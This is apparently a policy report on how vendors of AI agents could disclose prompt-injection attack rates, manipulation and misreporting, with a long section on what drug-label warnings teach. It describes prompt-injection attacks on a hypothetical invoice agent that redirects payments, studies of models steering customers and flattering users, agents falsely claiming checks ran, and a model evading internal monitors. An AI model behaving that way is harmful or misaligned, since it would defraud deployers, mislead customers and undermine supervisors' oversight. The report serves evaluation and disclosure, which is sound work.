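The Gray Swan figures are higher partly because its tests allow 15 attempts. But the two sets of tests also rank the models in opposite orders, with Luna doing best on OpenAI's and Sol on Gray Swan's. The differences in OpenAI's figures may be too small to mean much, while Luna's attack rate on the Gray Swan benchmark is more than twice Sol's. If the invoice agent ran on Luna, its vendor could truthfully advertise the lowest attack rate in the GPT-5.6 family by citing OpenAI's figures.

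OpenAI also separates direct from indirect attacks. In a direct attack, the user tries to override instructions that outrank the user's own, while an indirect attack arrives in material the agent reads. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks and about 75 times as often on indirect ones. The invoice agent would face direct attacks in its customer chat and indirect ones in its mailbox. A vendor that reported only the direct rate would leave out the greater danger.

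The wording of a result can also make a product look safer than it is. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, reported OpenAI's October results for a later model as robustness, the share of attacks that fail. About one attack in 35 succeeded, though a robustness of 97.13% sounds close to perfect.

Developers have also differed in how much detail they publish. VentureBeat observed in its coverage of Anthropic's spring 2026 card for Opus 4.8 that other developers' cards did not break prompt injection down by surface, as Anthropic's did. Publishing this detail put Anthropic at a commercial disadvantage. VentureBeat highlighted in the article's web address that a browser agent was "hijacked 31 percent" of the time before safeguards engaged, and journalists cannot get such a number from a developer that publishes only one blended average.

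### What the shared benchmark has fixed

The Gray Swan benchmark in Anthropic's card is the best available answer to this problem. Gray Swan built it with the UK AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and several developers. Competition participants looked for attacks in 28 scenarios covering coding, computer use and other tools. The attacks had to cause irreversible harm, such as leaking or destroying private data or misdirecting money. The organisers kept 1,130 attacks that worked well across several models.

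Because every model faces the same attacks under the same definition of success, buyers can compare developers at last. These are the rates within 15 attempts for models from four companies:

- **Anthropic:** 2.0% for Opus 5, 2.6% for Mythos 5 and 5.5% for the older Opus 4.8;
- **Meta:** 16.5% for Muse Spark;
- **OpenAI:** 20.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 20.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.5;
- **Google:** no directly comparable figure, because competitors had used Gemini 3.1 Pro to develop the attacks.

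A tenfold gap between Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol is hard to explain by details of the testing. A single attempt succeeded 0.2% of the time against Opus 5 and 3.1% of the time against Sol, so one attempt against Sol was more likely to succeed than a series of fifteen against Opus 5.

The comparison still has weaknesses. Anthropic tested its own models without added safeguards but tested its competitors' models through their public interfaces, which may include safeguards. That would tend to favour the competitors, but nobody outside those companies can tell by how much. The benchmark is also a fixed list, which has the drawback Anthropic itself describes, and it combines several surfaces in one score. Mythos 5 came close behind Opus 5 on the benchmark, but its rate in the browser tests without safeguards was eight times Opus 5's. A deployer that chose a browser agent by benchmark score alone would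 have missed this difference.

Benchmarks can also become too easy or contain errors. Anthropic has retired Gray Swan's previous benchmark, Agent Red Teaming, because Claude models had scored at or near the maximum for several releases. According to *Gray Swan*, an online profile of the company, Gray Swan and Anthropic had earlier found grading errors in that benchmark and corrected the published figures. Vendors should therefore disclose the benchmark version along with the score.

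Another limitation is that the company selling the model chose which results to publish, and its own models came out on top. Gray Swan now also publishes results itself in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which has 78 reports on individual models, including OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon, both from November 2026. Gray Swan promises to publish every result and keeps the test items private so that developers cannot train on them. Buyers still have to check which danger a score refers to. Gemini 4 Neon's 5.7% on chemical misuse, for example, covers users who seek help with chemical weapons. It does not show whether a supplier's email can make an agent redirect a payment.

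### The developer's product and the same model in a vendor's agent

The zero result in the browser tests came from Claude Cowork, one of Anthropic's own agent products, with auto mode on. Most vendors call a Claude model through its API from their own harness rather than resell Cowork.

Anthropic says the probes run in many of its products and auto mode is available in some, but it does not say in its account of the tests whether companies using the API get either. A vendor that builds the invoice agent on Opus 5 should therefore not repeat the zero result unless it has equivalent safeguards and has tested them.

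The 3.70% rate without safeguards does not describe the invoice agent either. Anthropic measured it in Cowork's harness, and Cowork never runs without probes. As with capability scores, the vendor's harness can change the result. It could lower the rate by removing suspicious text before the model reads it, or raise it by giving the model careless instructions. Only a test of the finished agent can measure the rate for the product the deployer is buying.

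Some safeguards against misuse redirect requests from Opus 5 to a fallback model, Opus 4.8. In the coding tests without safeguards, attacks on Opus 4.8 succeeded in 7.03% of attempts, over twelve times the rate for Opus 5. The software blogger paddo (2026) wrote in *The Cage Is in the Table Now* that in Anthropic's own attack tests of the later Claude Fable 5.1, every successful break ran on the fallback model. If those breaks include prompt injections, the weaker model determines the level of risk. A vendor that reports the main model's rate should report the fallback model's rate beside it.

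Replacing the main model has the same effect. Since the Opus 5 card, Anthropic has released Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2. It reports that Opus 5.5 did as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection test it published, but also that the model is more likely than earlier ones to follow some malicious instructions. Anthropic has continued to test for prompt injection, and *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists a section on it in the November card. OpenAI published its card for GPT-6 Sol on 7 October and its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) less than six weeks later, on 17 November. A vendor that keeps up with these releases has to repeat its own tests several times a year.

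Anthropic used to add evidence from a programme that paid live attackers for breaking its latest model. In July it was still setting up the programme for Opus 5 and promised to add the results. Vendors could run a similar programme on a copy of their own agent that has no access to real money.

### The numbers a deployer needs

For each surface on which it sells the agent, a vendor should give at least the following:

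- the version of the agent, its model and settings, any fallback model, and the date of the test;
- the number of scenarios, the attempts allowed at each, and what counted as a success;
- the kind of attacker, fixed or adaptive, and which model it had practised on;
- the number of attempts that succeeded and the number of scenarios that fell, each with its total;
- both of those counts without safeguards, and again with the safeguards that this deployer will actually have;
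- the share of legitimate work that the safeguards block by mistake;
- separate results for false documents that contain no hidden instruction.

Vendors should disclose the share of legitimate work their defenses block, because a filter that stopped every email would have an attack success rate of zero but be useless. They should also disclose how the agent handles false documents, because it could resist every injection in the Gray Swan benchmark and still propose paying an ordinary forged invoice. Neither result covers the harm an agent does when nobody is attacking it, so vendors have to report that separately.

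The firm can use these numbers to set the agent's permissions. Suppose the vendor reports that attacks succeeded in 6 of 60 email scenarios with safeguards on, and that in all six the attacker changed a supplier's bank details. The firm could let the agent prepare routine payments to existing accounts and have a clerk phone the supplier, on a number already in its files, whenever the details change. If the vendor reported only "99% robust", the firm would not know which payments to hold back. Either way, the firm would still have to test attacks on the agent in its own set-up, because the vendor's scenarios do not include the firm's mailbox.

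## Disclosing how an agent may manipulate or mislead people

An agent that ignores every prompt injection can still mislead the firm's customers and the clerks who supervise it. Attack tests do not measure this, so the vendor has four more questions to answer:

1. Can the agent change what people believe or buy?
2. Does it use deceptive or exploitative means when its instructions tell it to sell something or keep a customer?
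3. Does it do so when nobody has given it such a goal?
4. Does it misreport its own work to the staff who supervise it?

An agent's ability to change people's minds is separate from its tendency to deceive customers or supervisors. Tests measure that tendency by how often the agent deceives people under stated conditions. For example, one agent may be able to talk most customers out of a refund but never try, while a less persuasive agent may try in every chat and fail.

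*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026), distinguishes rational persuasion from manipulation by the means used. Rational persuasion offers relevant facts and sound reasons and leaves the person free to weigh them, while manipulation bypasses the person's reasoning. The researchers count manipulation as a harm in itself, even when it fails.

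### How well agents persuade

*Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026) tested a sales agent called Javo on 100 live websites. In the trial, 14.8 million visitors were randomly assigned to see no agent, Javo, or an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in the same harness. On 20 of the sites, some visitors got the site's human chat staff instead. Revenue per visitor was 10.0% higher with Javo than with no agent (95% confidence interval 5.1% to 14.9%). Among visitors who used the chat, Javo's rate of sales was 21.6% higher than the GPT-5.2 agent's and about the same as the human staff's, at 1.8% of the staff's cost per conversation. Tannenbaum's company was testing its own product, but an earlier experiment also found that a chatbot increased sales. In *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (2025), a retailer gave a chatbot to about two-thirds of 44,000 shoppers who had asked a question before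 buying, and an automatic reply to the rest. Tannenbaum puts the gain in sales at 16.3%.

The two agents in the GPT-5.2 comparison differed only in the model. Javo's maker had trained an open model on 4.6 million commercial conversations. A vendor that trains an open model in a similar way cannot rely on the original developer's persuasion tests for its disclosures.

In the laboratory, Akbulut and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants gave their view on a public policy, a choice between two investment funds or a choice between two food supplements. They then either read cards with one-sided arguments or chatted with the model for at least five exchanges. The model always had a hidden goal of moving the person towards one option. One version also had instructions to use manipulative tactics, while the other had instructions not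 to deceive or invent facts. Among people who started on the opposite side, these shares switched:

| Subject | Read cards | Model with a hidden goal only | Model with instructions to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investments | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Food supplements | 46% | 41% | 55% |

Instructions to manipulate made a clear difference only for supplements. The model was much better at changing minds about investments than about health, so a vendor cannot use a result from one subject to describe how persuasive the model is on another. The health result may partly reflect safety training, since participants found the model repetitive on that subject. The health cards, written as user reviews, were also unusually persuasive.

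The largest experiments on AI persuasion have been about politics. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain and found that filling replies with factual claims persuaded people more than tailoring the message to them did. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. A vendor that trains its agent to sell should therefore check whether the training has made it less accurate.

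### What an agent does with a sales target

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book from a real catalogue. One in five products, selected at random, were secretly marked as sponsored. Some participants used a search page, and the others chatted with one of five leading models. The detection score in the table is the share of the products a participant named as promoted that were sponsored. Participants who noticed no bias scored zero.

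| Condition | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chat, model told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chat, model told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Chatting by itself made little difference to the share of people who chose a sponsored book, but instructing the model to persuade more than doubled it. The five models did not differ significantly. The share fell slightly when labels and a warning were added, but that drop could be due to chance. A firm that wants to protect its customers should therefore remove the instruction instead of relying on labels and warnings.

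The models rarely made things up. They praised sponsored books almost every time, but the tactics most closely associated with success were adding caveats about the other books and describing them flatly. A customer would have trouble spotting either tactic because each sentence could be true.

Akbulut and colleagues counted eight cruder tactics, including appeals to fear or guilt, false promises and invented urgency. In conversations about public policy, 30.3% of the model's replies contained at least one of these tactics when it was instructed to use them. The figure was 8.8% when the model had only a hidden goal, even though its instructions forbade deception. The 8.8% is closer to the invoice agent's situation, because an order to keep refunds low also sets a goal without stating a method.

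Developers train models to refuse some harmful requests, but the models may still manipulate people. *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) found that leading models readily tried to talk people into harmful beliefs or illegal acts when simply asked. Newer models may refuse more often.

The firm therefore needs to know what instructions its agent receives. The firm writes some of them, but the vendor's harness may contain others, such as a line about reducing cancellations or favouring a partner's products. The vendor should disclose any such line and test the agent with and without it.

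### What an agent does without one

The evidence that models manipulate people unprompted is weaker. When Salvi and colleagues did not instruct the models to persuade, the models described sponsored and other books in almost the same way. In simulated conversations run by Akbulut and colleagues, manipulative tactics appeared in 1.9% of replies in the control condition and 22.3% in the hidden-goal condition.

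Sycophancy is the main exception. A sycophantic model tells people what they want to hear without being instructed to, because training rewards answers that people like. OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model in April 2025 after users complained of flattery. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., 2025) found that 11 models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. In two experiments with 1,604 participants, sycophantic answers made people more convinced that they were right in a personal conflict and less willing to repair it. Participants also rated those answers as better and trusted the model more.

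Customer satisfaction scores would therefore not reveal the problem, and might be higher because of it. If a clerk asks the invoice agent "This one looks fine, doesn't it?", the agent may say yes when it would not have done so in response to a neutral question. The vendor can test for this by asking the agent about the same invoices with neutral and leading questions and counting how often the answer changes.

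DarkBench, a 2025 set of test prompts, checks chatbots for sycophancy and other manipulative design, such as tactics that keep users talking. Such tests can measure how often a model behaves in these ways, but Akbulut and colleagues point out that they cannot show whether the behavior changes people's minds.

### False reports to supervisors

A clerk who approves payments sees the agent's report of what it did. If the agent writes "bank details checked against the supplier file" when the check never ran, the approval step loses much of its value.

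OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra for two kinds of misreporting. The first test gave the model coding tasks and checked its final message for false statements, such as claims to have finished or verified something. At the highest effort setting, the older GPT-5.6 Sol made such statements four times as often as Astra. In the second test, the model needed a search tool that was not working, and graders checked whether it disclosed this in its final message. Sol failed to disclose it ten times as often as Astra.

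OpenAI chose the coding tasks to provoke dishonesty and ran both tests without the standard instructions that discourage dishonesty in its products. The ratios are therefore useful only for comparing the two models. A vendor could easily adapt the second test by disconnecting the supplier database, having the agent process 200 invoices, and counting the payment proposals that don't mention the disconnection.

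An agent can also mislead a supervisor without lying about what it did. Anthropic found a surprising number of cases in which Claude Opus 5 stated an answer confidently even though it was unsure. A clerk who checks only the proposals the agent marks as doubtful would miss these cases.

Reading the model's reasoning is not a complete solution either. OpenAI reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its written reasoning and could sometimes evade internal monitors when testers told it to. The firm should rely on records that the agent cannot write, such as the accounting system's log of which supplier files the agent opened.

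### From the laboratory to the firm's customers

The persuasion figures do not measure how many customers an agent will harm. Akbulut and colleagues used invented funds and supplements, and few participants can have had strong views about two funds they had just heard of. Participants were also paid to keep talking, while a customer with a heating problem can close the chat.

People persuaded by an agent may also be content with the result. Salvi and colleagues offered participants $1 for their book, and those the models had steered kept the book about as often as everyone else. After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share keeping theirs fell by about five percentage points in the persuasion groups. For a real firm, the equivalent might be complaints and lost trust.

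Experiments can also understate the danger. These chats lasted one session and the sponsored books were chosen at random, whereas a real seller can match the product to the customer and try again later. Akbulut and colleagues leave the study of vulnerable people to future research, but the firm's customers include people who are elderly or in debt.

Sales figures can't establish whether an agent misleads customers. An agent that steers a customer from a suitable $90 heater to an unsuitable one at the same price leaves revenue unchanged. Tannenbaum reports that returns, complaints and unsupported claims stayed within limits set in advance. That is some reassurance about Javo, but a customer who never learns of the better heater has no reason to complain.

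### Legal lines a deployer could cross

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act has banned certain manipulative AI since 2 February 2025. It applies to companies that sell such a system and to those that use it, so both the vendor and the firm could break it. The ban has four conditions:

- the system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques;
- these have the aim or the effect of materially distorting people's behaviour, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision;
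- someone takes a decision that they would not otherwise have taken;
- the decision causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or the lower of the two for smaller companies. Article 5(1)(b) also bans exploiting people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation, again where significant harm is likely.

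The harm condition excludes many cases. A customer who loses an $80 refund because of a false deadline has probably not suffered significant harm, although a customer already in debt who takes on an instalment plan they can't afford may have.

Consumer law has a lower threshold. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission treats a statement or omission as deceptive if it is important to a consumer's choice and likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably. The Commission does not have to prove intent. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive bans misleading and aggressive practices that are likely to change an average consumer's decision, including whether to exercise a contractual right. The false refund deadline would probably violate both.

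Deployers are unlikely to avoid liability by blaming the software. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about refunds on bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

A firm also has a commercial reason to hide that its agent is an AI. Tannenbaum cites a 2019 field experiment on loan renewals in which telling customers at the start that they were talking to a chatbot cut purchases by more than 79.7%. Article 50 of the EU AI Act now requires that disclosure.

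### Manipulation in developers' safety frameworks

Leading developers' frameworks for managing severe risks treat manipulation less firmly than weapons or hacking. In April 2025 OpenAI moved persuasion out of its main framework, saying it would handle the risk through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. The commentary *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* objected that covering persuasion had been one of the best things about the first version. A critic told Fortune (2025) that the change was a mistake, given how persuasive models were becoming.

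OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and EU rules, lists harmful manipulation as a risk. The framework sets out risk tiers for hacking, weapons and loss of control but not for manipulation, and describes OpenAI's approach to manipulation as exploratory. It also argues that monitoring after release often suits this risk better than testing before release.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets an exploratory threshold for manipulation. A model reaches it if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes settings in a way that could reasonably result in severe harm. Anthropic tested whether Opus 5 could run an influence campaign on its own. A version without safeguards fell well short of doing so, and the finished model refused.

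These frameworks mainly cover elections, public opinion and large-scale harm. A vendor could truthfully write that its model is below the developer's manipulation threshold, and the firm would still know nothing about how the agent handles refunds.

### Whether manipulation can go on a label

Sceptics doubt that anyone can measure manipulation well enough. An anonymous safety researcher told Fortune that the risk is hard to evaluate before release and less clearly defined than the risk of helping someone build a weapon.

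Akbulut and colleagues found that the use of manipulative tactics does not reliably predict whether they succeed. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less belief change, and maligning other groups with more. Results in India usually differed from those in Britain and the United States. Simulated users also distort measurements of how often manipulative tactics appear. Under the same instructions, 64.5% of replies in simulated conversations contained such tactics, compared with 30.3% in real ones. Results also depend on the choice of simulator. Tannenbaum cites a sales benchmark on which models' scores with two different simulated customers were only weakly correlated (0.24).

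The definitions also differ. The AI Act's definition requires significant harm, while Akbulut and colleagues count bad methods whatever the result. The quiet tactics that worked best in the book experiment, faint praise and caveats for rival products, do not fit neatly into any of the DeepMind researchers' eight categories, so an agent could score zero on that list and still steer most of its customers.

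However, the book experiment measured steering without defining manipulation. Salvi and colleagues picked the sponsored books at random, so those books were no better on average than the rest. If people chose them much more often than one time in five, the promotion must be the cause. A vendor could repeat this experiment with heaters. It could also compare what the agent said about refunds with the firm's written policy, which requires no theory of manipulation.

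The sceptics are therefore right about a single score for manipulation, but a label can still report specific behaviours. Deployers also need a label even if they use monitoring, which OpenAI prefers. Monitoring can catch what tests miss, but the firm deploying an agent has to write its instructions and set its approval rules before the agent starts running.

### Statements the evidence can and cannot support

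A vendor could support statements like these with tests that already exist. The figures are invented.

- "With instructions to limit refunds, the agent misstated the refund policy in 9 of 600 test chats. Without them, it did so in 2 of 600."
- "We marked one heater in five as promoted, at random. The agent's first recommendation was a promoted heater in 21% of chats without a sales instruction and 54% with one."
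- "With the supplier database disconnected, 4 of 200 payment proposals did not mention it."
- "Our harness contains no instruction to favour a product or discourage refunds." The vendor can confirm this by reading its own instructions, though it says nothing about what the model learned in training.

Current evidence cannot support these:

- "The agent does not manipulate customers." No test covers every tactic. Even if the vendor found no false statement in 300 varied chats, the true rate could still be about 1%.
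- "Manipulation risk: low." Results vary too much by subject, country and instruction for one grade to cover them.
- "Safe for vulnerable customers." The main experiments recruited general online participants.
- "Customers are protected because we label promoted products." In the book experiment, more than half of the people who saw such labels still chose a sponsored book.
- "The agent raises sales by 10% without misleading anyone." A sales trial can support the first half of that sentence, but the second half needs someone to check what the agent told the customers.

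## What drug labels show about writing warnings

A vendor can state a risk accurately and still have no deployer act on it. Drug regulators have faced this problem for decades, and prescription records let researchers check what doctors did after a warning. Their studies suggest that warnings change whether people use a product more easily than how they use it. This is a problem for the vendor of the invoice agent, because most of what it has to tell the firm is about how to use the agent, such as which permissions to withhold and which payments a clerk should check.

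### The layers of a drug label

A US drug label gives the same information at several levels of detail. Federal regulations, published online in the eCFR, require a summary called Highlights, then a table of contents, then the full prescribing information in numbered sections. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains in *Prescribing Information Resources* that the sections are ordered by clinical importance.

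A boxed warning, the most prominent kind, appears in complete form at the start of the full prescribing information and as a summary in the Highlights. The Code of Federal Regulations (2017) limits the summary to 20 lines. The summary must be in bold type inside a box, under a heading that contains the word "WARNING" and names the warning's subject, and it must refer the reader to the complete version.

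The FDA reserves boxed warnings for life-threatening reactions that a doctor should weigh before prescribing, harms that careful use can prevent, and restrictions on who may have the drug. In *US Food and Drug Administration black box warnings*, Bindel and Seifert (2026) counted 626 drugs with boxed warnings. They sorted the dangers into 22 categories, such as heart damage or addiction, and found an average of 1.6 per drug. Even cancer drugs, which can harm many organs, averaged 2.1.

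If the FDA thinks a label is not enough, it can require a risk-management programme, known as a REMS. Some programmes require doctors and pharmacies to be certified before they prescribe or dispense the drug. Others, according to the FDA, require somebody to document a "safe use condition", such as a monthly laboratory test, before the pharmacy can dispense the drug. This requirement still applies if a doctor overlooks the warning on the label.

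### Whether doctors prescribe less

The better studies mostly use an interrupted time series, which projects the trend from before a warning forward and compares the projection with what happened. A simple before-and-after comparison ignores that trend and, as *Prescribing Variation in General Practices in England* points out, may overstate the warning's effect. An interrupted time series can also mislead, because some other event may have changed prescribing around the same time.

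In March 2020, just as the COVID-19 pandemic began, the FDA announced a boxed warning about psychiatric effects, including suicidal thoughts, for the asthma drug montelukast. *Changes in the Use of Montelukast for Asthma* (Shanmugam, Kesselheim and colleagues, 2026) tracked about 600,000 or more privately insured patients each month from 2017 to 2022. The number starting the drug fell immediately by nearly 30%, from about 5.8 to 4.1 per 1,000 patients a month, and stayed down. Overall use, including by patients already taking it, declined by only about 5% after two years. Use of other non-inhaled asthma drugs kept rising, so the pandemic probably does not explain the fall.

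Patients already on montelukast may not have heard of the warning, or may have taken the drug for years without trouble. Similarly, a firm that already runs an invoice agent has months of good results and would have to reorganise its accounts department to remove the agent. Vendors should therefore expect a warning to influence buyers more before the purchase than after.

The effect was much larger for varenicline, which helps people stop smoking. In February 2008 the FDA issued an advisory about suicidal thoughts and erratic behaviour. *Varenicline and Nicotine Replacement Use* (Desai, Good and colleagues, 2019) reports that the number of patients taking it in the veterans' health system fell by 68.7% within a year, from 32,581 to 10,182 a quarter. Prescriptions under Medicaid, the public programme for people on low incomes, fell by 38.0%. The boxed warning came only in July 2009, after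 most of the decline.

Besides passing on the FDA's message, the veterans' system required doctors to assess each patient's suicide risk before prescribing varenicline and to keep assessing it afterwards. Desai and colleagues think this and other internal measures probably explain the larger fall. But the system had also faced hostile newspaper reports and a congressional hearing, so the whole difference can't be attributed to the required assessment.

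Both drugs attracted unusual attention. *Influence of drug safety advisories on drug utilisation* (Morrow, Mintzes and colleagues, 2022) gives a more ordinary picture. It covers 24 advisories from Canada, Denmark, Britain and the United States, selected by fixed criteria and excluding any that coincided with another intervention. It compares prescribing after each advisory with prescribing in a country that had issued no such advisory or in an earlier period. After the 20 advisories that did not concern the dose, prescriptions fell by an average of 5.8% (95% confidence interval 0.7% to 10.9%). They fell by more than 10% after only five of the 20.

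The average effect of about 6% is probably the best guide to what a warning does by itself. The larger published effects come disproportionately from famous cases where journalists, hospitals and insurers reinforced the regulator's message, and few vendors of invoice agents will get that kind of help.

### Whether doctors follow the instructions

Many labels allow doctors to prescribe a drug but give them a specific task, and these warnings have worked less well than those meant to reduce prescribing.

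Troglitazone, a diabetes drug, could cause liver failure. Between 1997 and 1999 the FDA intervened four times to get doctors to test patients' livers, and the last version of the label called for 12 tests in the first year. These figures come from a study described by the consumer newsletter Worst Pills, Best Pills. Cisapride, a heartburn drug, could cause fatal heart rhythms in patients who had certain diseases or took certain other medicines. In June 1998 the FDA had these dangers added to the boxed warning, and the manufacturer wrote to health professionals.

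| Instruction | What doctors did |
|---|---|
| Troglitazone: test the liver before treatment | Tests rose from 15% of patients to 44.6% after all four interventions |
| Troglitazone: keep testing during treatment | 33.4% of patients had a test after one month and 13% after five months |
| Troglitazone: carry out every required test | Under 5% of patients |
| Cisapride: do not give it to patients at special risk | In the year after the warning, the share of users at special risk fell from 26% to 24%, 30% to 28% and 60% to 58% at three sites |

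The share of patients who got every required test is a strict measure, because even if doctors did each of 12 tests 78% of the time, independently, only about 5% of patients would get all 12 (0.78^12). But the monthly figures show that doctors tested at rates far below 78%. They also did the single test before treatment far more often than the repeated tests, which became less frequent as the months passed without problems.

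Monitoring can go better than this. *A Retrospective Review of Thiazolidinediones with Development of a Troglitazone Conversion Protocol* (Lindsey, Graham and McMurphy, 2003) found that at one veterans' hospital, 6% of patients on troglitazone had complete continued monitoring, compared with 54% of those on rosiglitazone, a newer drug of the same class. Doctors may have learned from troglitazone, or the newer drug's monitoring schedule may have been easier to follow.

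Doctors' not knowing what else their patients were taking does not fully explain the cisapride result. Another study, reported in Worst Pills, Best Pills, examined 131,485 cisapride prescriptions written after warnings first appeared on the label. About 3.4% overlapped with a medicine that the label ruled out, and in half of those cases the same doctor had prescribed both.

Warnings about particular groups of patients also tend not to affect use in those groups more than in others. When Australian and British regulators linked the diabetes drug pioglitazone to bladder cancer, they named the groups at higher risk. *Pioglitazone use in Australia and the United Kingdom following drug safety advisories* found that use fell substantially overall but did not fall selectively in those groups. Similarly, if a vendor warns only about invoices from new suppliers, some firms could stop using the agent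 altogether while the rest let it handle those invoices as before.

### Harm done by warnings

A warning can be wrong, or it can be correct and readers can still respond to it in a harmful way. Varenicline's warning appears to have been wrong. In 2016 a large trial found no significant increase in psychiatric effects compared with a placebo or nicotine replacement, and the FDA removed the boxed warning that December. At the end of 2018, the number of veterans taking the drug was still 42% below its peak. Desai and colleagues estimate that the drop in use left 20,544 more veterans smoking and may have led to 454 deaths. They concede that the estimate is speculative. It assumes that use would have stayed at its 2008 level, and it relies on quitting and death rates from other populations.

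The antidepressant warning has caused a much longer dispute. The FDA ordered a boxed warning for under-18s in 2004 and extended it to young adults in 2007. According to *Antidepressant Prescribing and Suicide/Self-Harm by Young Australians*, short trials had found suicidal thoughts or behaviour to be 1.95 times as common in young people on antidepressants as in those on a placebo (95% confidence interval 1.28 to 2.98). The FDA wanted doctors to watch these patients more closely.

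*Intended And Unintended Outcomes After FDA Pediatric Antidepressant Warnings* (Soumerai, Kappel and colleagues, 2024) reviewed the 11 most strongly designed of 34 studies on what happened after the warnings. Only one had measured whether doctors monitored patients more, and it found no evidence that they did. Several found that young people received less care. Poisonings with psychiatric drugs, which the researchers use as a proxy for suicide attempts, and deaths by suicide then rose markedly. Medical Xpress (2020) reported that an earlier study led by Soumerai estimated 5,958 excess suicides by 2010 among 64 million adolescents and young adults.

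In *Duty to Warn*, Spielmans, Spence-Sing and Parry (2020) defend the warning. They rely on randomised placebo-controlled trials and criticise the research that attributes suicides to the warning. Much of that research compares national totals for prescriptions and deaths, which cannot show whether the young people who died had gone without treatment. Estimates of excess deaths also depend on projecting the earlier trend forward for years, and the longer the projection, the more other causes could have affected the number of deaths.

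*The FDA "Black Box" Warning on Antidepressant Suicide Risk in Young Adults* (Fornaro, Anastasia and colleagues, 2019) describes two patients who refused antidepressants, partly because of the warning, and later attempted suicide. Nobody can know whether they would have done so if they had taken the drugs. The Cato Institute (2026), a think tank generally sceptical of regulation, points out that the suicide rate among 10- to 14-year-olds has tripled since 2001–2005, but a rise over so many years could have many causes.

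There is good evidence that treatment fell, but much weaker evidence that the fall caused thousands of deaths. Even defenders of the warning have little evidence that it led to the closer monitoring the FDA wanted. Research on such questions is limited in general. Goedecke (2018) reviewed 153 studies of regulators' actions and found that 55% measured drug use, only 27% measured health outcomes, and very few looked for unintended effects.

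Researchers who look for unintended effects often find that patients switch to other treatments. As veterans gave up varenicline, their use of nicotine replacement rose by 32%. *A systematic review of regulatory and educational interventions*, which covers sleeping pills, includes two studies that checked whether restrictions made patients switch to other drugs that experts advise against. Both found that they did. Morrow and colleagues found a less obvious unintended effect after the FDA recommended lower doses of the sleeping pill zolpidem in 2013. Doctors switched to weaker tablets, but patients received more of them, and the total amount dispensed was about 18% higher than expected.

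A firm that reads an alarming notice might likewise replace its invoice agent with a rival product whose vendor has disclosed nothing, or return the work to clerks, who also pay false invoices. A useful warning must therefore describe how to use the agent safely as well as what can go wrong.

### Trials of format and computer alerts

Better presentation improves understanding. Schwartz, Woloshin and Welch (2009) tested a "drug facts box", a one-page table showing how often good and bad outcomes occurred with a drug and without it. In one of their two randomised trials, 68% of people who saw the boxes chose the better of two heartburn drugs, compared with 31% of those who saw the usual small print from advertisements. In the other, 72% correctly stated the benefit of a cholesterol drug, compared with 9%. But the choices were hypothetical, and the readers were members of the public rather than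 doctors.

Understanding a risk does not reliably lead people to act on it. *Cardiovascular disease risk communication and prevention* pooled trials in which researchers told patients or their doctors the patient's risk of heart disease. People's estimates of the risk became two to three times as accurate. In the seven studies that measured it, doctors' prescribing did not change significantly (odds ratio 1.16, 95% confidence interval 0.80 to 1.69). The interval is wide enough that a worthwhile effect is possible, but the result gives vendors no reason to think that a clear table is enough to change what deployers do.

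Computer alerts warn doctors as they prescribe. In the review *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, 8 of 13 randomised trials found that alerts improved prescribing. Among studies with weaker designs, 50 of 56 found an improvement, which is a reason to be cautious about vendors' before-and-after success stories. Only three of the 13 trials reported on patients' health, and two of those found a benefit.

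Doctors also dismiss many of the drug safety alerts their software shows them. In a 2006 review, van der Sijs and colleagues found override rates between 49% and 96%. Some overrides are correct, because the doctor has information that the software lacks. But a doctor who dismisses nine alerts for good reasons is likely to dismiss the tenth without reading it. This is alert fatigue, a practical example of the problem with excessive warnings that courts have worried about.

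An alert that blocks the order is much harder to ignore. Strom and colleagues (2010) tested one that blocked orders combining warfarin, a blood thinner, with an antibiotic that makes it more dangerous. Doctors dropped the combination in 57% of cases, compared with 14% in the control group. But the researchers ended the trial early because four patients got treatment they needed late.

### The evidence and the heeding presumption

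As a description of behaviour, the courts' presumption that people heed adequate warnings is hard to reconcile with the drug studies.

Prescription totals alone do not refute the presumption that doctors heed warnings. After the montelukast warning, about 70% of the expected new users still started the drug, but the FDA had advised doctors to decide case by case. A doctor who read the warning, considered the patient and still prescribed the drug had followed that advice. It is fairer to judge the presumption by whether doctors follow precise instructions. If a court had presumed that every troglitazone patient's doctor would carry out all the tests on the label, it would have been wrong about more than 95% of patients.

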